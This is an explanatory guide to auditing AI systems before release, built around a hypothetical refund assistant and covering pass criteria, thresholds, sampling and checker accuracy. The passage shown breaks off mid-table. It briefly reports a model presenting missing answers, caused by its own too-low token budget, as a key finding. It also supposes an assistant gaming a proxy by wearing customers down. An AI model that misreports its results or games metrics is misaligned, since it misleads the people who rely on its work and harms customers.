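# Auditing AI systems before deployment: success criteria, representative samples and expert labels

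## What a pre-deployment audit is and what it measures

A pre-deployment audit is a documented check of whether an AI feature meets stated criteria on cases like those it will face after release. The feature may be a chatbot for customers, a tool that summarises medical reports, or a model that picks out welfare applications for investigation. A case is a single item to judge, such as a request and the system's reply, or a whole conversation. The organisation decides what a good output looks like, gathers cases, has people who know the work judge them, and compares the share of failures with a limit it set beforehand.

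A hypothetical retailer wants to release an assistant that handles customers' refund requests. For each request, the assistant looks up the order, reads the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the request to a human agent. It will handle 20,000 requests a month. Of these, 85% (17,000) are routine, such as an unworn jumper sent back on time. Another 13% (2,600) are policy exceptions, where the written rule and a fair outcome may differ, such as a late return of a parcel that arrived late. The remaining 2% (400) involve legal threats or suspected fraud. The retailer has set a release threshold of 5%, so it will release the assistant only if the audit shows a failure rate below 5%, which is fewer than 1,000 failures a month at full volume.

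### Why a benchmark score is not enough

The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM) that the retailer rents from an AI company, and the model has high benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and physics. A high score on it is decent evidence of general knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the assistant will find the current refund policy instead of last year's, or send the money to the right card. Those things depend on what the retailer built around the model: the prompts (standing written instructions), the documents the assistant can search and the tools through which it acts. The audit should therefore test the whole system on the job it will do after release.

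The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), attributes the difference to context and complexity. A hospital can tolerate much less made-up information than an internal helpdesk can, and every data source or process connected to a model adds a possible point of failure. In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), IMDA therefore rejects a single passing mark for all applications, but it accepts public benchmarks that are well designed and match the context. The benchmarks ready for use in January 2026 covered undesirable content and malicious prompts. IMDA recommends none for bias in decisions or leaks of sensitive data, because those risks depend too closely on the application.

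Judging only the final reply can mislead too. IMDA points out that an application can give the right answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. If the refund assistant approves a late return after reading the policy on gift cards, the feature is broken even though the customer is happy. An auditor therefore wants the trace, which is the full record of what the system did on one case, including its tool calls and the documents it retrieved.

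### Who does the checking

An organisation examines its own feature in an internal check, while outsiders examine it in a third-party audit. The meaning of "assurance" is less settled. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the term from accounting in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They define an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment and with the aim of finding fault. Assurance, in their definition, also covers the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve the system. They want third parties to carry it out. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, uses the word in almost the opposite sense, applying "evaluation" or "assurance" to a product team's checks of its own work and treating independence as central to an audit.

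By that standard, much of what companies call auditing is something else, so readers of an audit report can learn more from who did the work and what they examined than from the label. For the refund assistant, a check on outcomes would mean judging a batch of replies. Assurance in Kim and colleagues' sense would also cover who wrote the criteria, whether the refund agents had any say in them, and who had the power to stop the launch.

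Independence matters because an audit involves many small judgment calls. A product team with a launch date chooses the cases, words the criteria and settles the borderline calls, and these choices can all favor launching even if everyone is honest. An outside auditor has less reason to favor launching, but also knows less about the work and may get to see less of it. Kim and colleagues describe this trade-off between internal audits, which risk conflicts of interest, and third-party audits, which risk missing critical data.

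Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies and is quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he also warns that auditors who sit among a company's staff come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Chiodo was talking about the companies that build the most powerful models, but the refund assistant raises the same difficulty on a small scale, because only the retailer's own agents can explain which exceptions they really grant.

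### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The best public account of such testing in ordinary businesses comes from Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a chatbot for passengers at Changi Airport, an email drafter for wealth managers at Standard Chartered bank and a summariser of medical reports at Changi General Hospital. The pilot excluded proofs of concept. Testers had to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application, and they had to examine the application as well as the underlying model.

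Deciding what to test left little time for running the tests. Most testers ran a few hundred cases. Deployers worried most about inaccurate output, then about breaches of the rules governing their business and about unsafe content. Some started from a comprehensive catalogue of AI risks and cut it down. Others, including the airport, started from what mattered to the deployer and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation found that both approaches were workable, though regulated firms were more comfortable with the first and the second was quicker.

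Turning a concern into a metric was harder, because most of these applications produce free text and there were few precedents for what a good answer looked like. The airport's testers, for instance, measured false refusals as the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's remit. Ready-made metrics could miss serious errors. A standard score for summaries may give every key claim in a document equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps is bad however well it scores on the rest.

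Test data caused the most trouble, and 13 of the 17 participants said that finding or generating it was a major challenge. Participants seldom used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. The hospital had historical records, but people had to annotate them afresh before using them in an automated test. In ten of the use cases, testers simulated scenarios, often using an AI model to write the prompts. Simulation is a sensible way to find out how a system fails, but it can't show how often the system will fail in use, because testers invent the mix of cases instead of drawing it from customers.

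At the hospital, the tester, Softserve, tested more than the final summary. It compared the facts the system had extracted from the source reports with a medical expert's version. It then ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the standard clinical guideline and checked the resulting recommendation. With these two added tests, Softserve could trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or to faulty reasoning from a correctly read one. Neither test needed a model judge (an AI model that applies the criteria in place of a person).

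Subject-matter experts were needed at every stage, from narrowing down the risks and choosing metrics to labelling the data, checking the automated evaluators and interpreting the results. Few people had realised how much of the experts' time this would take, although everyone accepted in theory that experts were necessary.

The pilot is good evidence of where testing is hard, but it provides no evidence on whether testing keeps bad systems off the market. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with selected users, so only one test strictly came before release. The organisers did not ask for the test results, and the testing firms have a commercial interest in testing. The testers had also not settled on common methods. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the participants' wishes, including standards under which two testers of the same system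 would reach the same outcome.

IMDA built its Starter Kit partly on these lessons. It released a draft for consultation in 2025 and version 1.0 in January 2026. Version 1.0 adds bias in decision-making to the draft's four risks and concentrates on testing before release. The guidance is voluntary and mostly sound, but it repeats an incorrect claim from one of the pilot's testing firms that about 10,000 prompts will detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If one output in 10,000 fails, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes roughly 92,000 tries.

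### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to test the systems it classes as high-risk before they go on the market or into service. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. *Article 10*, from the same source, requires testing data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and that take account of the setting in which the system will work. Neither article specifies a number, so the provider chooses the metric and the threshold, and thereby decides which errors matter most and how many are tolerable.

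In most cases the provider also assesses its own system. The European Commission's text of Article 43 requires internal control, with no outside body involved, for all but the first of the categories in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. None of this applies yet. After the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. A retailer's refund assistant would probably fall outside both groups.

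US federal agencies already work under a rule of this kind. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to a vendor's model or code must test the system another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs. Each system also needs an impact assessment, reviewed by someone in the agency who took no part in the system's development. This review is more independent than a check by the development team but less independent than a third-party audit. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

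Agencies had a year to comply or switch the systems off. FedScoop, in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, asked 28 of them about their compliance by the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. Several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had published no update. The decision about which uses need testing can matter as much as the testing itself. The Department of Energy had reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements.

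### Failures, flags and the basic measures

A case fails when the output breaks a pass criterion, a written rule that says when the output on a single case is acceptable. The failure rate is the number of failing cases divided by the number of cases. For the refund assistant it is an average over three very unequal groups:

failure rate = 0.85 × (rate on routine requests) + 0.13 × (rate on policy exceptions) + 0.02 × (rate on legal threats and suspected fraud)

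An assistant that failed all 400 legal and fraud cases but handled every other case correctly would have a failure rate of 2%, well within the retailer's threshold. A single overall limit therefore gives small groups almost no protection, however serious their cases.

Nobody can read a failure rate off a machine. Somebody, or some model, has to look at each output and either flag it or pass it, and that checker makes mistakes. To measure the mistakes, the auditors compare the checker's verdicts with reference labels, the judgements that the audit treats as correct. "Positive" here means a failure, much as a positive medical test usually means bad news. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 of the assistant's replies, of which 40 are failures according to the reference labels:

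| | Reference label: failure | Reference label: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags it** | 32 (true positives) | 48 (false positives) | 80 |
| **Checker passes it** | 8 (false negatives) | 912 (true negatives) | 920 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real failures that the checker catches (32 of 40, or 80%). Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes (912 of 960, or 95%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (only 32 of 80, or 40%). The base rate is the same as the failure rate, the share of real failures among all cases (40 of 1,000, or 4%).

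An audit needs to state what "positive" means every time, because many tools count a good output as the positive. Those tools would report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% for the same checker and replies.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 of 1,000 replies in a batch fail, this checker, at the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 160 failures and wrongly flags 40 good replies. Its precision doubles to 80%, although the checker is no better. In the first batch, where failures are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. A retailer that counted flags in that batch would report a failure rate of 8% and hold back an assistant whose real rate was 4%.

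## Defining good performance

A checker can flag failures only after someone has decided what counts as a failure. The retailer has to name the outcome it wants, choose what to judge, list the ways the refund assistant can go wrong, grade them by harm, write pass criteria and set release thresholds. In practice, people go back and forth between these steps, because reading real cases changes their minds about what they wanted.

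### Starting from the outcome

A useful statement of the assistant's purpose is that customers get the refunds they are due, the retailer doesn't pay refunds it doesn't owe, and anyone with a difficult case reaches a person who can settle it. The retailer's first version will probably be something like "handle refunds faster and more cheaply", which is a good reason to buy the assistant but gives nobody a way to judge a reply.

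In a guide about AI features in Atlassian's Confluence software, a product manager at the company recommends answering three questions before writing a prompt: what the user is trying to achieve, what they will use the output for, and what happens if the AI gets it wrong. The product manager also warns against counting time saved or heavy use as success if users' trust suffers.

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of medical AI should work backward from the change in patients' health that they want to achieve. Developers more often start from a standard score such as AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. A model can do well on such a score without making patients healthier.

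Whether an AI model's test results are good enough depends on how a hospital will use the model. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease, for example, with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much as an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Human experts can't identify the disease from an ECG alone, but there is some evidence that AI models can. Developers know the true diagnosis only for patients who had both tests, so they test the model on those patients. If a hospital then runs the model only on patients whose doctors have already ordered a scan, it may avoid some unnecessary scans, but it won't find the people whose disease everyone has missed. To find them, it must run the model on everybody with an ECG. The disease has a different base rate in that larger group, so the precision measured on the first group no longer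 applies.

### When the target is wrong

The best-known case of a wrong target is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. A 2019 study in *Science* examined the algorithm, and *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts the study. The algorithm predicted the future cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

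Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but the health system used to spend a hypothetical $8,000 a year on the white patient and $5,000 on the Black patient. A model that forecasts spending accurately will rank the Black patient lower. Something similar happened on a large scale because the US health system had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A measure closer to actual need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

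An audit that compared the forecasts with later bills could easily have passed this algorithm. It was, in Ragnedda and Ruiu's words, "competently predicting the wrong thing". They think audits that begin after an institution has chosen its objective can end up certifying an unequal policy. They therefore want every audit of a consequential system to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why each proxy, or measurable stand-in, represents the real goal. They also want the people affected to have a say in the objective before release.

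This is an opinion article, but the health algorithm supports its main claim well. Recording who chose the target would probably not have been enough, though, because cost seemed sensible to the people who chose it. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure, how sick the patients were. An auditor can usually do the same on a small scale.

One tempting proxy for the refund assistant's performance is the share of requests closed without a human agent, but an assistant could score very well on it by wearing customers down until they gave up. Agreement with the agents' past decisions is a better proxy. But if agents used to grant exceptions mainly to customers who complained loudly, an assistant that copied them would be just as unfair and still score highly. To test either proxy, the retailer could take 50 closed requests, ask senior agents what each customer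 was really due, and check how often the proxy's results match their answers.

### Listing failures by reading cases

The retailer also has to decide what counts as a single case. It judges the whole request, from the customer's first message to the payment, refusal or hand-over, together with the trace. If it judged one reply at a time, it would miss an assistant that promises a refund in one message and forgets it in the next. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar give a similar example in their guide *AI Evals*. For an agent that cancels orders, a test might check that it selected the right order and waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled.

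A team that only listed likely failures in a meeting would miss many of them. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend having a domain expert read at least 30 traces and write free-form notes about anything that looks wrong. When starting out, the expert should note the first failure in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones. The team then groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. An AI model can help group the notes and search for more examples, but only after the expert has read the first 30 traces, because its early guesses could bias the expert. The expert stops reading when new traces no longer add or change a failure type. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces.

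*AI Evals* says that reviewers should record problems even when they are outside the model's control. If a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should note the missing link even if the system has no way to fetch one. This is good advice for an audit too, because the problem affects the customer whichever component caused it.

### Discovery and confirmation samples

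The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems seem to require that metrics and thresholds be defined before testing. Without such a rule, a team could look at the results first and then write criteria that its system passes.

Husain and Shankar warn that reviewers with a detailed rubric can become so busy checking its items that they overlook everything else. Reviewers' idea of a good output also changes as they read, an effect that Shankar and other researchers named "criteria drift" in 2024. *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that passes refunds to a human exactly as the policy requires. A reviewer realises how frustrating this process is for customers only after reading several conversations. Someone using a rubric written beforehand would have marked them all as correct. Husain and Shankar describe their guide as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". It rests mainly on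 their experience as teachers and consultants, though the effect is also familiar from marking essays.

An audit can use two sets of cases, a discovery sample and a confirmation sample. The team reads the discovery sample to find out how the system fails and to write the criteria, which it can revise as often as it likes. It then freezes the criteria, the thresholds and the system itself, and draws a confirmation sample of fresh cases. Labellers apply the frozen criteria to these cases, and only these cases count toward the failure rate. The team therefore settles the criteria after reading some cases but before the test that matters, which seems to be the purpose of requiring that criteria be defined in advance.

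The discovery sample can't be used both to define failure and to measure how often it happens. Suppose that 8 of 100 discovery cases look like failures, and the team then decides that four of them were acceptable. The failure rate drops from 8% to 4%, which is below the retailer's threshold, without anyone cheating. The four decisions may have been right, but the team knew how each one would change the result, which it wouldn't have known with fresh cases. If the engineers had also rewritten the assistant's prompt until all 100 cases passed, the measured failure rate would be 0%, but it would be almost useless for predicting how the assistant would handle the next customer.

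The discovery sample also has the wrong mix of cases. Husain and Shankar advise picking varied traces and then looking for more of the failures already found, so the sample contains a much higher share of failures than ordinary traffic. This explains why *AI Evals* says a 70% pass rate may indicate a more meaningful test than 100%. That is sensible for cases chosen to stress the system, but on a confirmation sample that resembles production, a 70% pass rate would mean 6,000 failed refund requests a month.

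Husain and Shankar use the same principle when they check a model judge against human labels. They put 10% to 20% of the labelled examples in a training set from which they can draw examples for the judge's prompt, use 40% to 45% to refine the judge, and keep the remaining 40% to 45% for one final test.

Sometimes the confirmation sample reveals a kind of failure nobody foresaw. The retailer should then report the result under the frozen criteria and describe the new failure beside it. If the failure is serious enough to need a new criterion, or the engineers change the assistant to fix it, the old confirmation sample becomes part of the discovery sample and the retailer has to draw a new one. Another confirmation sample is expensive, which is a good reason to read plenty of cases at the start.

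### Writing the pass criteria

Suppose the retailer's senior agents have read their discovery sample and grouped their notes. They then grade each type of failure by how much harm it does and to whom, and write a rule that another agent could apply without asking what they meant.

| Failure in the discovery sample | Harm | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund that the policy allows | Serious: the customer loses money | The decision follows the policy in force on the day of the order |
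| Pays the wrong amount or the wrong card | Serious: the customer or the retailer loses money | The amount and the card match the order record |
| Announces a refund before the payment has gone through | Serious: the customer waits for money that may not come | The assistant announces a refund only after the payment tool confirms it |
| Refuses a late return although the parcel itself came late | Serious: the customer pays for the retailer's delay | If delivery was late, the assistant counts the return period from delivery or passes the request to an agent |
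| Answers a legal threat or a suspected fraud itself | Critical: the retailer may face a lawsuit or a large loss | The assistant passes the request to an agent and makes no decision |
| Writes a stiff or long-winded reply | Minor: the customer is mildly annoyed | None; labellers note it, but the case can still pass |

The last row matters as much as the others because if a clumsy sentence could fail a case, the failure rate would mix annoyances with lost money, and a 5% threshold would have no clear meaning. The fourth row came from criteria drift. A strict reading of the retailer's policy allows the refusal, and the agents noticed it was unfair only when they saw it happen.

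### Pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 5

Each criterion in the table has two possible answers. Many organisations use a scale from 1 to 5 instead, partly because quality seems to come in degrees. *AI Evals* recommends pass or fail, and Atlassian's product manager also has model judges return pass or fail, to keep decisions fast and clear.

The main problem with scoring on a scale is that people average the scores, which can hide failures. Suppose labellers score 100 replies from each of two assistants. The first assistant gets a 5 on 90 replies and a 1 on ten, while the second gets a 5 on 60 and a 4 on 40. Both average 4.6, but only the first failed any requests. Labellers also differ in what they mean by a 3, and a release decision needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable. With pass-or-fail labels, the people who know the work draw that line case by case, whereas with a scale somebody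 usually draws it later on a chart.

Scales carry more information than pass/fail grades. A developer comparing two versions of a prompt may see the average score rise from 3.8 to 4.1 even though the number of outright failures has barely changed. An organisation that wants this detail can keep the scale, define each point with an example, and specify in the rubric which points count as a pass. It can then use the pass rate to decide whether to release the system and give the engineers the more detailed scores.

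### Every check or a weighted score

A refund request has to meet five criteria, so the retailer also needs a rule for combining them. It could pass only cases that meet all five, or it could give partial credit, perhaps with more weight on the more serious criteria.

If the assistant meets each of the five criteria in 98% of cases, its average score is 98%. The share of cases that fail at least one criterion is 2% if the failures all fall on the same cases, 10% if they never overlap, and 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5) if they are independent. An assistant with this average could therefore be well within the retailer's 5% threshold or at twice the limit. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the average leaves out how the failures overlap.

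Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had to define good performance when it tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the models' work against the rubric items on which they would judge a human employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues still call 65% "a failed task" because they would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a colleague had submitted it. A task would be fit to hand over only if a model met every item.

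Partial credit can hide a wrong conclusion. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. That conclusion was wrong, but much of the remaining work might be good, and a weighted score would give credit for it.

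In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An organisation choosing between them on the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either. The gap may not carry over to other work, because this is one research group's work judged by its own standard, and the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The retailer therefore has a reason to run its own test.

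The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video, gives no partial credit. An AI deliverable passes only if human evaluators judge it at least as good as one by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a pass rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The projects differ from Epoch AI's, so 15.8% and 65% are not directly comparable. Still, the two kinds of figure give very different impressions of how close these systems are to doing the work alone.

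The right rule depends mostly on whether a person will see the output before it takes effect. If an employee revises every draft of an email, a draft that is 80% right may save time, and a weighted score fairly measures how much. The refund assistant moves money without human review, so a case that breaks even one criterion has failed. The retailer bases its release decision on the share of cases that pass every check, and gives its engineers the pass rate for each criterion so they know what to fix.

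### Right once or right every time

An LLM can answer the same request differently each time. An assistant may handle a test case correctly and later get it wrong when a customer words it slightly differently.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how much scores fall when models must be right consistently rather than on a single try. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then used the six answers to work out how often a model would answer every variant in a family correctly on all four of four tries. The average for the same five models was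 86%.

Small differences between models grow under this stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. The gap would have grown even more if errors fell at random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so sixteen independent tries would all succeed only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its actual rate was 92.4% because its errors tended to recur on the same questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

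The finding about variants is perhaps more useful to an auditor. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three in its family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on just one question, and the other three were answered correctly on every try. A retailer that tests one wording of each situation can therefore miss a failure that the next customer's wording will trigger, and repeating the same test might not reveal it.

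The exam is harder for models than ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had got wrong, so the percentages don't carry over. People also made mistakes on the original question in each family. Individuals were right 90.8% of the time, and all four people who tried the question were right in only 86 of the 136 families. A rule that demands perfect consistency from an AI system but only ordinary competence from staff holds them to different standards.

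The retailer's 5% threshold applies to single tries, because each customer's request happens once. At that rate, a customer who makes four requests has about a 19% chance of at least one failure, if the failures are independent. Consistency needs its own test where a single error would do serious harm. The retailer could write 20 typical legal threats, put each in four wordings, send each wording four times, and require a hand-over every time. It would run this stress test alongside the confirmation sample and leave the results out of the failure rate.

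### Setting the thresholds

A release threshold needs to be justified, ideally by the harm failures cause and how often people now fail at the same job. To measure the human failure rate, the retailer takes requests that its human agents handled last year and has senior staff judge how each was handled by the new pass criteria, without telling them which agent handled it. Organisations often skip this step and compare the AI with an imaginary human who never makes mistakes.

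Suppose the agents fail on 4% of routine requests, 12% of policy exceptions and 2% of cases involving legal threats or suspected fraud. That makes 680, 312 and 8 failures a month, for a total of 1,000 out of 20,000, or 5%.

The retailer then estimates costs. A failure on a routine request costs it $40 on average, in money wrongly paid, repeated contacts and lost customers. The agents' failures on routine requests therefore cost 4% of $40, or $1.60 per request. Using the assistant saves $2 per request in staff time. The retailer breaks even if the assistant's failures cost no more than $3.60 per request, and at $40 each that means a failure rate of 9%. In general:

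break-even failure rate = (cost of the agents' failures per request + saving per request) ÷ cost of one failure by the assistant

| Group | Requests a month | Agents' failure rate | Cost of one failure | Saving per request | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 17,000 | 4% | $40 | $2 | 9% |
| Policy exceptions | 2,600 | 12% | $100 | $1 | 13% |
| Legal threats and suspected fraud | 400 | 2% | $1,000 | $0 | 2% |

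The saving is smaller for policy exceptions because the assistant passes many of them to an agent, and it is zero in the last group because all of those requests should go to an agent.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. The $40 might be an average of $60 for wrongly refusing a refund and $20 for wrongly paying one. The $3.60 would then cover a failure rate of only 6% if all of the assistant's errors on routine requests were wrong refusals, but 18% if they were all wrong payments. An auditor who sees only the overall failure rate can't tell these cases apart.

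At the break-even rates, the assistant would fail 1,876 times a month, or 9.4% of the time. The retailer would be no worse off than today, but there would be 876 more failures. If a cheaper model doubled the saving on routine requests to $4, the break-even rate would rise to 14% even if the replies were no better. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to examine how a system's savings and burdens are shared, which matters here because the company keeps the saving while its customers bear many of the errors.

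The retailer therefore also requires that customers see fewer failures than they do now. The agents' failure rate of 5% is a stricter limit than 9.4%, so it becomes the release threshold.

An assistant could fail all 400 legal and fraud cases and still meet the overall limit. At $1,000 each, those failures would cost $400,000 a month, more than ten times the $36,600 the assistant saves. The retailer sets a separate limit of 2% for this group, or eight failures a month. It sets no separate limit for policy exceptions but will report their failure rate separately, because an assistant could stay under 5% overall while handling them badly.

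The result of a comparison with humans depends on which humans the organisation picks. In Hong's November study, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none reached the level Epoch AI expects of its employees. Both comparisons are legitimate, so an organisation that chose between them after seeing the results could get the verdict it preferred. Current practice can also be a poor standard. The retailer's agents get one in eight policy exceptions wrong, and an assistant that only matched them would keep the service bad. In the health algorithm's case, past practice caused the problem.

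Even at the same failure rate, the assistant can pose more risk than a human agent. An agent who misreads the policy harms one customer, and a colleague may notice, but an assistant that retrieves last year's policy can repeat the mistake with thousands of customers before anyone sees a pattern. This is a reason to set the limit somewhat below the human rate, though the calculation doesn't show how far below. The cost figures are also rough, since a lost customer could plausibly be worth $20 or $200. The retailer should record its estimates, repeat the calculation with higher and lower ones, and have someone with authority sign the final limits before anyone labels the confirmation sample.

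## Sampling cases that represent production

Once someone with authority has signed the thresholds, the retailer can draw its confirmation sample. It plans to label 400 requests and use them to estimate how often the assistant will fail on 20,000 requests a month. The reliability of that estimate depends largely on how the retailer picks the 400.

### Drawing the sample

The population is the full set of cases that the result should describe. For the retailer, these are the refund requests that customers will send after launch. Those requests don't exist yet, so the retailer uses the closest substitute it has, the requests its human agents received over the last three full months. The period has to be long enough to cover weekends, sales and month-ends, but short enough that the products and the refund policy are still current. Three autumn months won't include returns of unwanted Christmas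 presents, so a retailer launching in December should add last January's requests or state in the audit that it didn't test post-Christmas returns.

The retailer then lists every request in the window. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. Mistakes in it are hard to spot later because a request missing from the list can never enter the sample. If the assistant will answer both emails and web chats but the list covers only chats, even a random sample will contain no emails. Amsterdam's welfare model had a related problem because its training data did not match its applicants.

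Each line of the list should be one case, which for the retailer is a whole request. The export from its customer service software holds 63,100 tickets, but some customers opened two or three about the same parcel. The retailer merges these, which removes 2,900 duplicates. It keeps separate requests that look alike. If 500 customers ask to return the same badly fitting jacket, those are 500 cases, and deleting 499 would make easy requests look rarer than they are.

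The retailer removes another 200 requests because they were in the discovery sample or serve as examples in the assistant's prompt. That leaves 60,000 requests, of which 51,000 (85%) are routine, 7,800 (13%) are policy exceptions and 1,200 (2%) involve legal threats or suspected fraud. The shares haven't changed, but they might have if the discovery sample had included several hundred of the fraud cases.

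A computer gives each request a random number and takes the requests with the lowest numbers until it has enough. The retailer saves the program and its starting value (the seed) so that an outsider can repeat the draw. The retailer shouldn't ask staff to pick typical requests instead, because people tend to pick tidy ones.

Some of the selected requests will be unusable. For example, the software might delete customers' photos after 30 days, and 12 of the 200 routine requests in the sample might have depended on a photo of damaged goods. Replacing them with the next 12 on the list would remove damaged goods from the test without anyone noticing. The retailer should record how many cases it lost and why, and work out how much they could change the result. If six of the other 188 requests fail, the failure rate is about 3%, but it would be 9% if all 12 missing requests had failed too.

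### Random, stratified, clustered and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every request on the list has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the population. But the sample will contain few rare cases. A sample of 400 would hold about 340 routine requests, 52 exceptions and only 8 legal threats or suspected frauds. If the assistant fails on a fifth of all such threats and frauds, there is a 17% chance (0.8^8) that all eight in the sample would pass.

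A stratified sample avoids this. The retailer splits the list into groups, called strata, draws at random within each group, and takes extra cases from the small ones. It has to know each group's share of production to weight the results afterwards. It sorts the 60,000 requests by the codes that agents assigned at the time, some of which will be wrong. Wrong codes make the results for each group less accurate, but they don't bias the overall rate as long as the shares come from the same codes. For example, a legal threat that an agent coded as routine stays in the routine group, where the random draw can still pick it up.

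"Clustered" sampling can mean two different things. In *AI Evals*, clustering means grouping traces with similar content and taking some from each group. This gives a discovery sample plenty of variety, although the groups depend on which features the software compares. In survey statistics, a cluster sample consists of whole batches, such as requests from 20 randomly chosen days, usually because batches are easier to fetch than scattered cases. Requests from one day tend to resemble each other, since a courier strike can fill a whole day with the same complaint. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

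design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each batch and ρ (rho) is the correlation between cases in the same batch. With 20 requests from each of 20 days and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 400 requests carry about as much information as 205 drawn independently.

In a targeted sample, the team looks for failures. It might search for unusually long traces, repeated attempts, a particular sequence of tool calls or angry feedback, or have a model flag likely failures. This is by far the fastest way to collect examples of a rare failure, but every signal misses some failures. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and a model trained to flag failures will mostly find the kinds it was trained on. *AI Evals* therefore advises keeping some random traces in every batch.

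A targeted batch can't give the overall failure rate. The retailer might run the assistant on a month of past requests, 20,000 in all, find 1,000 in which it called the payment tool more than once, and read a random 100 of these. If 30 are failures, that suggests about 300 failures among the 1,000, but the other 19,000 could contain none or 2,000. The retailer could estimate the overall rate by also reading a random sample of the other 19,000 and weighting the two strata by their shares of all requests, 5% and 95%. This wouldn't work if a member of staff had picked the 100 by eye, because nobody would know each request's chance of being selected.

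### The refund assistant's 400 cases

The retailer chooses a stratified sample of 200 routine requests, 120 exceptions and 80 legal threats or suspected frauds. Labellers apply the frozen criteria and find 34 failures:

| Group | Share of production | Cases labelled | Failures | Failure rate | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 85% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 510 |
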